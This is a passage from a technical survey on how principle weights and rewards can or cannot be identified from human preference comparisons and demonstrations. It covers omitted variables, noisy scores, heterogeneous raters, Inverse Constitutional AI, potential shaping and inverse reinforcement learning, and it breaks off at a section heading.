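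Now suppose each extra point of harmlessness also comes with 100 fewer words, perhaps because refusals are short. The gap becomes d₁ + d₂ + (d₁ − d₂) = 2d₁, and the fitted weights are (2, 0), so the raters seem indifferent to harmlessness. In both cases the model predicts every choice probability in the dataset correctly, so checking its fit on similar pairs would not reveal that a principle is missing.

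When length is only partly determined by the scored principles, the fitted weights still pick up part of its effect. If choices are close to even, each fitted weight is roughly the true weight plus the weight on length times the principle's slope in a regression of the differences in length on the differences in the scored principles. A principle that correlates negatively with length therefore gets too little weight when raters like long answers, and too much when they like short ones.

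Omitting a principle that is unrelated to the others mostly shrinks the estimated weights. Suppose the true weights are 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, each pair differs by one point on one of these principles, and a coin toss decides which response is 100 words longer. The length difference shifts the log-odds up or down by 1. Averaged over the two cases, raters choose the more helpful response 84% of the time and the more harmless one 69% of the time, which gives estimated weights of 1.67 and 0.80. Both are too small, but their ratio is 2.1, close to the true ratio of 2.

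Adding length to the model solves the problem only if length varies separately from the other principles. In the first two examples it doesn't, so the three weights would not be identified. If length varies only a little on its own, the weights are identified, but their estimates have the inflated variances described in the previous section.

A researcher must also decide whether a taste for long answers counts as one of the raters' values. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* distinguishes the reward people would assign after considering everything relevant from default tendencies, such as a liking for concise answers or familiar formats. If a default adds a fixed amount to the reward of each response, the Bradley-Terry model can fit it perfectly, and the researcher cannot tell it from a considered preference using the choices alone.

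### Noise in the scores

Errors in the principle scores also distort the weights. If helpfulness were the only principle, random errors in its scores would only shrink its weight towards zero. With two correlated principles, these errors also shift weight to whichever one the researcher measures more accurately.

Suppose the true weights are 0.1 on each principle, so that most choices are close to even, and the true score differences are normally distributed with a variance of 1. The researcher measures helpfulness exactly, but the harmlessness differences contain independent, normally distributed errors with a variance of 0.5. With unlimited data, the fitted weights are approximately

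(Σ + Ω)⁻¹Σw,

where Σ describes the true score differences and Ω is the covariance matrix of the errors.

| Correlation of true score differences | Fitted weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.100, 0.067) | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | (0.120, 0.060) | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | (0.147, 0.042) | 3.5 |
| 0.95 | (0.179, 0.016) | 11 |

The true ratio is 1 in every row. When the principles are correlated, the accurate helpfulness score contains information about true harmlessness that is missing from the noisy harmlessness score, so the regression uses helpfulness as a partial substitute. This can reverse the order of the weights. If raters give helpfulness a weight of 0.1 and harmlessness a weight of 0.2, and the correlation is 0.8, the fitted weights are about 0.19 for helpfulness and 0.08 for harmlessness.

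More comparisons only make the estimates more precise around the wrong values. Scoring each response several times helps, provided the errors are independent. Five scorings reduce the error variance from 0.5 to 0.1 and the ratio at a correlation of 0.8 from 3.5 to 1.5.

Errors probably differ across principles. In HelpSteer2, for example, annotators agreed much more about helpfulness than about coherence. If that gap reflects measurement error, a fit to those scores would tend to understate how much coherence matters.

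### Raters with different weights

Suppose half the raters care only about helpfulness, with weights (4, 0), and the other half care only about harmlessness, with weights (0, 4). The two responses in each pair differ by one point on one principle. Raters who care about that principle choose the better response 98% of the time, and the rest choose at random. The better response therefore gets 74% of the pooled choices for either principle, and the fitted weights are (1.05, 1.05). Every rater cares about only one principle, but a reader would conclude from the fitted weights that raters balance the two equally.

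As in the earlier example with a random rater, shares near 100% have little room to rise, so the merged weights also fall short of the raters' average, (2, 2). In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), 90% of people prefer the second of two responses by 0.5 units of reward, while 10% find it offensive and prefer the first by 10.5 units. About 56% of choices favour the second response, even though its average reward is lower. *The Sign Estimator* likewise concludes that the standard approach can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

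Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that one binary comparison from each anonymous rater is not enough in general to recover the separate groups' weights, even with infinitely many raters. In their proof, half the raters have weights w and half have −w. The two groups' probabilities of choosing a given item from a pair add up to one, so each item is chosen half the time overall. The data therefore look the same whatever w is, and the same as if everyone chose at random.

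A choice among three responses can distinguish these cases. Suppose the responses score 1, 0 and −1 on one principle, and the two groups have weights of 3 and −3. Under the standard extension of the model, the probability of choosing a response is proportional to e raised to its reward. Each group usually chooses its favourite extreme and picks the middle response only 5% of the time. If everyone chose at random, they would pick it a third of the time. With weights of 1 and −1, the groups would pick it 24% of the time, so the middle response's share also indicates how strongly the groups disagree.

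The general theorem, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from a 2012 paper by Fox, Kim and colleagues, identifies the whole distribution of weights from one such choice per rater. It assumes:

- Rewards are linear in known features, and choices follow the logistic model.
- Each choice set contains at least three responses.
- The distribution of weights has finite moments that do not grow too fast, which is true of normal and uniform distributions.
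- The features of each response vary over an open set that includes zero.
- Raters' weights are independent of the features of the responses they see.

Preference datasets can easily violate the last two conditions. Yes-or-no labels and whole-number scores do not fill an open set, and assigning safety prompts to safety-minded raters makes the weights and features dependent.

Binary comparisons can still identify rater types under some conditions. The counterexample behind the negative result needs raters with exactly opposite weights, so it cannot arise if everybody gives helpfulness a positive weight. For models with a separate reward for each item, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that a mixture of two Bradley-Terry types is identifiable except at parameter values that have zero probability under any continuous distribution.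 More comparisons per rater also help. Chidambaram and colleagues note that enough varied binary comparisons from one person identify that person's weights. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) shows that if every voter's weight vector has length one, a single comparison per voter identifies the average vector and two identify the whole distribution.

Three-way choices do overcome a similar limit in another model. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) assumes that people's rewards for different items are jointly normal. Best-of-three choices can identify how those rewards correlate across people, which pairwise choices cannot do.

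In practice the gain from three-way data may be modest. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and took one choice from each user. They then trained a separate language model for each type they inferred. Switching from binary to three-way data raised accuracy on held-out choices from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% for both opposing groups, but lowered it slightly for the third group, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained on a large amount of data with the true types known reached 71% to 77%.

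An even split can also come from raters who have no preference but must choose. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous binary choices reveal only the average direction of preference. Such choices cannot distinguish between lasting disagreement among people, inconsistency within each person, and forced answers. Asking each person twice measures the lasting disagreement. In the example with weights (4, 0) and (0, 4), a pair with d = (1, −1) splits the raters evenly, but each rater would change their answer about 4% of the time when asked again. Letting raters abstain measures how often they have no strict preference.

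### Attention and defaults

Even one rater may apply the same values differently to different pairs. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* writes the log-odds for a pair as

η + β × (true reward gap),

where β reflects how much attention the rater gives to the difference and η is a default tendency to pick one response. As an earlier section explained, if β can vary freely between pairs and there are no defaults, choices reveal only the direction of each gap. The paper's Proposition 3 also covers unrestricted defaults, and then the choices reveal nothing about the rewards. For any rewards and any level of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the data exactly.

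For example, suppose the log-odds are 1.5 at d = (1, −0.5) and 1 at d = (0, 1). Weights of (2, 1) with no defaults fit these log-odds. Weights of (−2, −1) with defaults of 3 and 2 also fit, but would mean that raters dislike both principles and have strong habits that push them the other way. That explanation is far-fetched, but only an assumption about defaults can exclude it.

Smaller defaults are plausible. The paper reanalyses an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. When the true difference between the bars was the same, an extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, almost as large as the increase from a one-step improvement in the bar itself. The direction of causation is unclear, because people may look longer at whatever they are about to choose.

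If people tend to choose the first response they see, showing the responses in random order keeps that habit from favouring either one, but the estimated reward gap still shrinks. If the true gap is 1 and position adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability, people choose the higher-reward response 69% of the time on average, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.80 under the Bradley-Terry model.

Uneven attention can change the ratio of the weights. Suppose raters value helpfulness and harmlessness equally, with weights (1, 1), but harmful content is subtle and they give only a quarter as much attention to pairs that differ in harmlessness. If each pair differs on only one principle, the fitted weights are (1, 0.25). Because the raters missed most of the harm, the researcher would wrongly report that helpfulness counts four times as heavily as harmlessness.

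### Recovering principles from real datasets

In all the examples above, the researcher already has a list of principles. Findeis and colleagues' method, Inverse Constitutional AI, derives the list from the data. A language model reads sampled pairs and proposes principles that might explain each choice. A model then labels the pairs on each principle, as described earlier. Finally, a language model uses the selected principles, or "constitution", to predict the original choices.

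In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the result comes from the list of principles itself. They compared several ways of turning the same principles into a decision, using three datasets (PRISM, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena) and six combinations of dataset-reading models. A majority vote counts how many principles favour each response. A priority vote follows the most accurate principle that applies. They also tried a refined method that discards weak principles early and rewrites borderline ones. The table gives average accuracy on held-out choices.

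| How the principles are combined | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Ensemble of decision trees | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the original principles held fixed, the language-model judge and the majority vote agreed in only 73.4% of comparisons. Refinement raised that to 78.4%. Clifford and colleagues suggest that the judge fills gaps in the constitution with its own preferences, so some of its accuracy may not come from the written principles.

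The experiments distinguish three kinds of ambiguity that can go unnoticed in a single list of principles. One is ambiguity about what each principle means for a given pair of responses. Two different models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether an original principle applied. When both thought it did, they agreed on which response it favoured 72.2% of the time in the detailed results (the paper's summary gives 73.0%). When a single model was run twice, the corresponding figures were 87.0% and 80.5%. A model's disagreement with itself resembles random noise in the scores, which repeated scoring can reduce. The additional disagreement between models suggests that they interpret the principles differently, and repeated scoring by one model would not remove that difference.

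It is also unclear what kind of rule should combine the principles. A weighted sum lets several minor principles outweigh a major one, whereas a decision tree can make one principle matter only when another applies. The ensemble of trees could represent such interactions but did no better than the majority vote with refined principles, which gives little reason to prefer a more complicated rule. However, the trees may have been too small or the data too noisy to find a better one.

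The third is the weight of each principle within a weighted sum. A majority vote is a linear rule with equal weights. A priority vote is also a linear rule if each weight is twice the next one down, because the top applicable principle then outweighs all those below it combined. Each constitution has 30 principles, so the largest weight would be more than 500 million times the smallest. With the original principles, the two rules agreed on 83.4% of comparisons, and their accuracies differed by less than a percentage point. The choices are therefore poor evidence for any particular ratio of weights, since they barely distinguish these two very different sets.

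Sparse autoencoders are another way to find candidate principles. These neural networks re-express a model's internal representation of a text as a small number of active features drawn from a large set. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) explores them as an alternative to Inverse Constitutional AI's language-model pipeline. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applies a related technique to a reward model. It uses GPT-4o to describe each feature from the texts that activate it, then labels features positive or negative by how their activation correlates with human preferences. One positive feature covers ethical considerations such as privacy and respect.

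Features found this way need not match a list written in advance, so they may help uncover principles the list omitted. But a feature's correlation with preferences can differ from its weight. If raters care only about helpfulness, and helpful responses also tend to be harmless, a harmlessness feature will correlate positively with their choices even though its weight is zero.

### Priorities that do not reduce to one weighting

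Some people may have no single set of weights, even before their choices are pooled with other people's. Flanigan and Si model a person as having several priorities, each of which ranks every possible decision rule. In the earlier choice between one's mother and a thousand strangers, protecting family and saving the most people both matter to the person, but there may be no fixed rate at which they would trade one for the other.

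Forced choices hide this kind of conflict. Suppose someone picks at random whenever helpfulness and harmlessness disagree, because neither consideration decides the choice. They choose each response half the time both at d = (1, −1) and at d = (5, −5), and weights of (1, 1) fit both results. At d = (5, −4), however, those weights predict that the person will choose the more helpful response 73% of the time, but the true figure is still 50%. Other people might always put one priority first, such as harmlessness, so that no amount of helpfulness compensates for a loss of it.

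An even split may also mean that none of the person's priorities is at stake, as in Flanigan and Si's example of whether a trolley should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag. The Bradley-Terry model treats this indifference the same way as a conflict between priorities that each matter a great deal, with a reward gap of zero in both cases.

Priorities about a rule as a whole are harder still to detect. Flanigan and Si prove that choices between isolated pairs can contain no information about some of these priorities, including some concerned with proportionality or equal treatment. In those cases, even a researcher who suspects the priority exists cannot confirm it from the choices.

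Fitted weights summarise the choices people make when they have to choose, whatever lies behind those choices, so they can reasonably be used to predict similar choices. They give weaker support to the claim that a person values helpfulness twice as much as harmlessness, since that person might reject any fixed rate of exchange between the two. Flanigan and Si propose asking people about their priorities directly and letting them report indecision. In their simulations, forcing a choice caused large errors on some measures and modest ones on others, while reports of conflict or indifference substantially reduced the number of questions needed to learn a person's preferences.

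## Reward ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning

People's choices between two responses give evidence about a reward, and so does their behaviour over time, such as the route a driver takes or how a tutor runs a lesson. Inferring a reward from such behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers have long known that many rewards explain the same behaviour, and they have worked out how this ambiguity depends on the kind of data.

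In the usual setting, a person takes an action in each state, which earns a reward and leads to another state, possibly at random. A reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as one received now, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The discounted sum of rewards is the *return*. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return.

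If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy has a return of zero and is therefore optimal, so a zero reward is consistent with any behavior. This is the extreme case of what Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, call degeneracy, where a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal. They suggest choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives.

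Degeneracy matters less to someone who only wants to copy the behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that may never recover the expert's reward, but whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert's under that reward. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts this engineering aim with that of economists, who estimate preferences to understand the people who hold them. Anyone who reports principle weights as a finding about raters shares the economists' aim.

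### A cone of weights

With a linear reward r = w·φ, the expected return of an action is w·μ, where μ is the expected discounted total of the principle scores after taking that action and behaving optimally from then on. If a person who behaves optimally takes action a when action b was available, then

w·(μₐ − μ_b) ≥ 0.

*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits Ng and Russell with the theorem that the weights consistent with a policy are exactly those that satisfy all such inequalities.

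Suppose a tutor chooses a lesson plan that totals one point more on helpfulness and two points less on harmlessness than the alternative. The difference in totals is (1, −2), so w₁ ≥ 2w₂. On another occasion the tutor gives up one point of helpfulness for three points of harmlessness, so w₁ ≤ 3w₂. Together these inequalities imply that neither weight is negative and that, if both are positive, w₁/w₂ is between 2 and 3. The weights (2.5, 1), (25, 10) and (0, 0) all satisfy both inequalities. Since multiplying a solution by any positive number gives another solution, the possible weights form a cone with its tip at zero. More demonstrations can narrow the cone but, like noiseless choices between responses, they cannot determine the length of w.

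A margin rule selects one direction from the cone. Among weights w of length one, those that maximize the smaller of the two advantages have a ratio of 2.5, but the tutor's ratio could just as well be 2.1. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts the objection that margin methods treat the demonstration as a clear winner that must beat every alternative by a fixed amount. A tutor who found the choice difficult would violate that assumption.

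A cone can also shrink to its tip, where all weights are zero. Suppose the same tutor once chooses a plan that is one point worse on each principle. This choice requires w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0, which leaves zero weights as the only solution. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) proves more generally that the zero reward is the only linear reward left when no hyperplane separates the features of the expert's actions from those of the other actions. For the tutor, this result means that the tutor made a mistake or cares about something the scores leave out, not that the tutor has no values.

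### Potential shaping

Some changes to the reward preserve optimal behaviour in every environment. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for each step. Over n steps, the added terms contribute

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀),

because the potential of every intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the episode ends in a state with zero potential, only −Φ(s₀) remains. If it goes on forever and γ is below 1, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero and the result is the same. The person's actions have no effect on the starting state, so every course of action gains or loses the same amount.

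For example, suppose a person starts in state A and can go to the final state C directly or through B. The discount factor is 0.9 and the potentials of A, B and C are 2, 10 and 0.

| Step | Original reward | Added term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | 5 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | 3 |
| A to B | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 | 8 |
| B to C | 5 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −5 |

Under the original rewards, the direct route returns 5 and the route through B returns 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. Under the shaped rewards, they return 3 and 8 − 0.9 × 5 = 3.5. Shaping lowers both returns by 2, the potential of A, so the route through B is still better by 0.5. But someone reading the shaped rewards would conclude that the person dislikes going from B to C, even though no step has a higher reward under the original rewards.

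Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced this transformation in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change other than shaping and positive rescaling may make the resulting policy suboptimal. In a single known environment, many more changes preserve the optimal policy. For instance, if the reward for going from B to C rises from 5 to 100, the route through B remains optimal.

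Shaping affects principle weights only if the principles can reproduce the added terms. Most cannot, but a principle that measures progress might. Suppose each turn of a tutoring session is scored by how much it reduces the student's confusion, and every session continues until none is left. Without discounting, the scores in a complete session add up to the student's initial confusion. Two sessions that start with the same confusion therefore have the same total, so preferences between them are consistent with any weight on progress. If some sessions ended with the student still confused, the totals would differ and the weight would affect the preferences.

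### Behaviour with noise

Occasional mistakes make behaviour more informative, just as they do for choices between responses. In the common *soft-optimal* model, the log-odds between two actions are proportional to the difference in their long-term values. If the constant of proportionality is 1, the person in state A goes through B 62% of the time, which reveals the gap of 0.5 between the values of the two routes. If the reward for going from B to C were 100, the person would almost never take the direct route.

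Shaping survives the noise. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that one can assign any long-term value v(s) to each state and still find exactly one reward that produces the observed policy. In their formula, the reward for action a in state s is

λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state),

where π(a|s) is the probability of the action and λ measures the noise. A count of unknowns agrees. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards, but the probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. The remaining n are the free values.

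*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) traces the ambiguity to the policy depending only on differences between actions in the same state. Prompt offsets arise in the same way, with prompts in place of states. But in inverse reinforcement learning, an offset to a later state's value also changes how attractive that state is to reach, so the reward for the previous step must change to compensate.

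Setting every v(s) to zero gives a simple representative, in which the reward is the logarithm of the action's probability. In the three-state example, the rewards are −0.47 for going from A to B, −0.97 for going from A to C and 0 for going from B to C. These reproduce the behaviour exactly, though they are very different from the original rewards of 1, 5 and 5. Cao and colleagues observe that many methods implicitly involve this kind of choice, which amounts to assuming that the demonstrator ignores the future.

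Recent work has extended the result without removing the ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves it for very general state and action spaces, where the reward is identified up to shaping and changes to events that never occur under the policy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that richer data do not help, but restricting the form of the reward can. If the reward depends only on the state, behaviour identifies it up to a constant exactly when every non-constant potential would add a term that varies with the action. This condition fails if all actions lead to the same next state. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) searches the rewards consistent with the data using priors that favour sparse or low-rank ones. Such a prior chooses among rewards that fit the data equally well, as the lasso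 penalty does with correlated principles.

A deadline can also help identify the reward. Even if the reward for each action stays the same over time, a person's behaviour may change as the deadline approaches, and those changes help to separate immediate rewards from future ones. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is then identified up to a constant if the final payoff is known, every state can be reached in the same number of steps, and the available actions sufficiently vary the time spent in each state. These conditions don't hold in an environment that always alternates between two groups of states, where adding c to every reward in one group and subtracting c/γ from every reward in the other leaves behaviour unchanged.

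### What each kind of data leaves free

Skalse and colleagues apply their framework to several data sources. Their theorems assume unlimited data, a known environment and discount factor, and, for noisy data, a known noise level. A *trajectory* is a complete sequence of states and actions that begins in a possible starting state, and a *fragment* is any finite stretch of one.

| Data | Changes to the reward that remain possible |
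|---|---|
| All optimal actions in each state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Soft-optimal policy | Potential shaping; moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing its average |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Only the rewards of impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state; unreachable steps |
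| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Always rescaling and impossible steps; in some environments, other changes that preserve the order of rewards and keep zero at zero |
| Noiseless comparisons of trajectories | At least rescaling, shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and unreachable steps |
| Preferences between lotteries over trajectories | Exactly the three changes in the row above |

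The second row allows a change in reward that trajectory comparisons rule out. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, adding 4 to the reward for one state and subtracting 4 from the reward for the other does not affect the policy. The change would alter the choices of a rater who compares trajectories, because the rater sees which state occurred.

Noisy comparisons of fragments are the most informative data in the table because the fragments can be very short. Raters can even compare a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero. If they choose the step 73% of the time and their precision is 1, the step's reward must be 1. Such comparisons determine the zero point of the rewards as well as the differences between them. Fragment comparisons can also detect shaping. Raters would choose the step from B to C over the step from A to B 98% of the time under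 the original rewards and almost never under the shaped ones, while comparisons of the two complete routes would give the same results under both.

This result relies on strong assumptions. Raters must be able to judge isolated steps, even when the alternative is no step, and the log-odds of their choices must equal the difference in total reward multiplied by a known precision. As with choices between responses, if the precision were unknown, the choices would not determine the scale of the reward. Under many other kinds of noise, they would not determine the size of the reward differences.

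Identifiability also depends on the lengths of the fragments. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* points out that when both fragments have the same number of steps, as they do in many datasets, and rewards are not discounted, adding a constant to the reward for every step does not change the preference probabilities. It can still change the best policy. In a grid where each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, the best policy takes the shortest path. Adding 2 makes the reward for each step 1, and the best policy then avoids the goal forever. Comparing a one-step fragment with a two-step fragment would reveal the constant.

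Preferences between lotteries (gambles over trajectories) can reveal the relative sizes of rewards even when the rater's choices are noiseless. The same paper describes a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that is equally likely to yield a gain of unknown size or a loss of 10. A noiseless rater always ranks the gain above the safe outcome and the loss below it, whether the gain is 11 or 9, but the risky action is better only if the gain is 11. Asking the rater to choose between the gamble and the safe outcome would show whether the gain is larger than the loss.

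Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity when each rules out reward functions that the other allows. In a single environment, the gain is often small because most sources leave the reward ambiguous in similar ways.

### Language-model responses as one-step decisions

A preference dataset for language models fits this framework if the prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the episode ends after the response. The final state has zero potential, so shaping adds γ × 0 − Φ(x) = −Φ(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x. If raters compare only responses to the same prompt, Φ(x) can differ between prompts, and −Φ(x) is the prompt offset c(x) from the earlier section. If they also compare responses to different prompts, Φ(x) must be equal for all prompts, so shaping adds the same constant to every reward.

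One can also treat a response as a series of steps, one for each sentence or token, with the prompt and the text so far as the state. Shaping can then move reward from one step to another. If two sentences have rewards of 2 and 1 and there is no discounting, a potential of 5 after the first sentence and 0 elsewhere changes the rewards to 7 and −4. The total is still 3, so comparisons of whole responses cannot determine how the reward is divided between the sentences.

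For linear rewards, the null-space test also applies to comparisons of longer episodes, where d is the difference between the two trajectories' discounted total scores. A researcher who scores each turn of a conversation therefore needs pairs of conversations whose totals vary separately, even if the scores vary a lot from turn to turn.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* observes that comparisons of single steps carry no information about the discount factor γ, and that such comparisons are the usual case in fine-tuning language models. This doesn't matter if a conversation ends after one response. If it continues, the best response may depend on how much the user's later turns count, for example when a clarifying question is less helpful now but leads to a better answer.

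### Several environments or discount factors

Watching the same person under different conditions can separate immediate rewards from future ones. In the three-state example, let g be the reward for going from A to B minus the reward for going from A to C, and let V be the value of being in B. The log-odds of going through B are g + γV. When γ = 0.9, the person goes through B 62% of the time, so

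g + 0.9V = 0.5.

Many pairs of values satisfy this equation. Now suppose the person discounts the future more steeply, with γ = 0.5, perhaps because the task is more likely to be interrupted. The original rewards imply that the person goes through B only 18% of the time, which gives

g + 0.5V = −1.5.

The solution is V = 5 and g = −4, as in the original rewards. The shaped rewards would have predicted 92% under the second discount factor, so the new observation rules them out.

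Cao and colleagues prove that soft-optimal policies for the same reward in two environments identify it up to a constant if the environments differ enough in their discount factors or the effects of actions. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses shaping to describe how this can fail. If shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second gives the same alternative reward, both policies are consistent with that alternative.

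The three-state example does not meet the full condition. Adding the same amount to both rewards for leaving A still changes nothing, because nobody returns to A and no choice depends on the value of being there. Prompts in a one-step dataset have the same property, so varying the discount factor could never reveal their offsets, although an environment in which people choose between prompts could.

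The conditions must also differ by a reasonable amount. An error of 0.01 in the difference between the two log-odds changes the estimate of V by 0.025 when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, but by 1 when they are 0.9 and 0.89. Cao and colleagues note more generally that the equations need to be well conditioned, the same requirement that near-collinear principles violate.

If researchers can design the tasks, even noiseless behaviour identifies the reward. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suppose that a person has lasting concerns, such as courtesy to pedestrians, and that each task adds a known reward, such as a bonus for parking successfully. In their construction, the person can stay in a state or move to a reference state with a reward of zero. If the task subtracts 0.3 from the state's reward, staying shows that the original reward is at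 least 0.3, and leaving shows that it is at most 0.3. Each task halves the range of possible rewards for every state at once, so ten tasks narrow a range from −1 to 1 to a width of about 0.002. The known rewards also fix the scale, which would otherwise be undetermined.

One could not ask ordinary raters for anything close to that construction. Amin and colleagues therefore also study tasks that the researcher does not choose. Their algorithm keeps a set of possible weights, acts according to the centre of the set, and removes part of the set whenever a person corrects a significant mistake. With d features, the number of mistakes larger than ε grows no faster than d² log(d/ε). This limits the number of corrections but does not guarantee that the algorithm learns the weights, because if the same task kept recurring, it would soon stop making mistakes and stop learning.

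In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and colleagues distinguish experimental ambiguity, which observing other environments can remove, from representational ambiguity, which they consider superficial. They prove that two rewards that depend only on the state produce the same optimal policies in every task, whatever known reward the task adds, if and only if the two rewards differ by a constant.

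Other people's behaviour can be part of the environment. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies a player who responds to another player's policy, and finds that a single fixed pair of policies may not identify the responder's exact reward. It aims instead for a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses. Observing how the player responds to several opponents could help identify the reward, just as observing several environments can.

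### Unknown rationality

All these results assume that the researcher knows how people turn rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) considered the case where both this process and the reward are unknown. Any behaviour then has several explanations that fit it perfectly. A person may be pursuing a reward competently, or pursuing the opposite reward and always choosing badly, or acting out of habits that have nothing to do with any reward. They argued that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem, because some degenerate explanations are about as simple as the reasonable one.

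The Bradley-Terry model has the same ambiguity. Weights of (2, 1) with a precision of 1 give the same choice probabilities as weights of (−2, −1) with a precision of −1. A negative precision would describe raters who tend to pick the response they like less, and researchers exclude this possibility by assuming that precision is positive. That assumption is sensible for a rater who reads two short answers carefully, but it is less safe when one response contains a subtle error that persuades most raters, since they would then tend to choose the response they would reject on reflection.

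Milder mistakes about rationality can distort the estimates without reversing them. Suppose an observer knows that going from B to C is worth 5 and sees the person go through B only 18% of the time. If the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9 when the true one is 0.5, they will mistake the person's impatience for dislike of the first step of the route through B, and conclude that this step is worth 6 less than going directly to C, when the true difference is 4.

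### Partial return and regret

Raters who compare fragments may judge them by something other than total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* contrasts two measures they might use. A fragment's *partial return* is the sum of its rewards, and its *regret* is the amount by which its actions reduce the expected return compared with acting optimally. In one of the paper's examples, a car speeds towards a wall but has not yet hit it, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first fragment has the higher partial return because only the scrape has been penalized so far. The second has the lower regret, and most people would probably prefer it.

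The paper proves that comparisons based on regret identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one, with or without noise and even if the discount factor is unknown. Comparisons based on partial return do not guarantee this when choices are noiseless, when episodes vary in length, or when fragments contain a single step. The paper also reports human preferences collected in a grid-based delivery game, where regret predicted choices better than partial return and led to policies that matched people's preferences more closely. However, regret requires raters to recognise good decisions, which is harder in a specialist subject than in a simple game.

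Assuming the wrong basis for raters' preferences gives the wrong rewards. In the three-state example, going from A to B and going from B to C are both optimal, so each has a regret of 0, while going directly from A to C has a regret of 0.5. Raters who judge single steps by regret would split evenly between the first two, although the original rewards are 1 and 5. A researcher who assumed that raters judge by partial return would fit rewards of 0, 0 and −0.5, plus an unknown constant. If the constant is zero, these are the original rewards after shaping, with each state's optimal value as its potential, and the route through B is still best. With a constant of −1, the fitted rewards wrongly favour the direct route, which returns −1.5, over the route through B, which returns −1.9.

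The partial-return and regret accounts agree when raters compare complete responses to the same prompt. Regret is then the reward of the best possible response minus the reward of the one shown, and the best response's reward cancels from the comparison. The accounts differ for excerpts from longer conversations and for comparisons between prompts. A rater who judges by regret would compare a limerick with an explanation of a tax rule by how close each comes to the best possible answer to its own prompt. Any prompt offset raises the rewards of the best answer and the actual answer equally, so it would cancel even from these comparisons. A researcher who interpreted such choices as based on partial returns would assign the same reward to the best answer to every prompt, even if the rater cared much more about one question than the other.

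## Which ambiguities change what the policy does

Two rewards that no comparison can tell apart may still train identical policies. Skalse and colleagues give an exact test for when this happens. Let f(r) be the data that a reward r would generate with unlimited sampling, and let g(r) be whatever someone wants to compute from the reward, such as a policy. The ambiguity in the data is harmless for that use if

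f(r₁) = f(r₂) implies g(r₁) = g(r₂), for all rewards r₁ and r₂.

Equivalently, the ambiguity is harmless exactly when one could compute the output from the data alone, without first picking one of the rewards that fit. This condition is often easier to check.

When comparisons link all the responses to each prompt and the rater precision is known, the choice probabilities fix every reward gap within a prompt, so the remaining ambiguity doesn't affect any use that depends only on those gaps. *Greedy choice* picks the response with the highest reward, and *best-of-n* samples n responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Both depend only on the order of the rewards within a prompt, so offsets and changes of scale never affect them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is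 always optimal for best-of-n, whatever the size of its scores. Training a language model on the reward also depends on the size of the gaps.

### The KL-regularised policy

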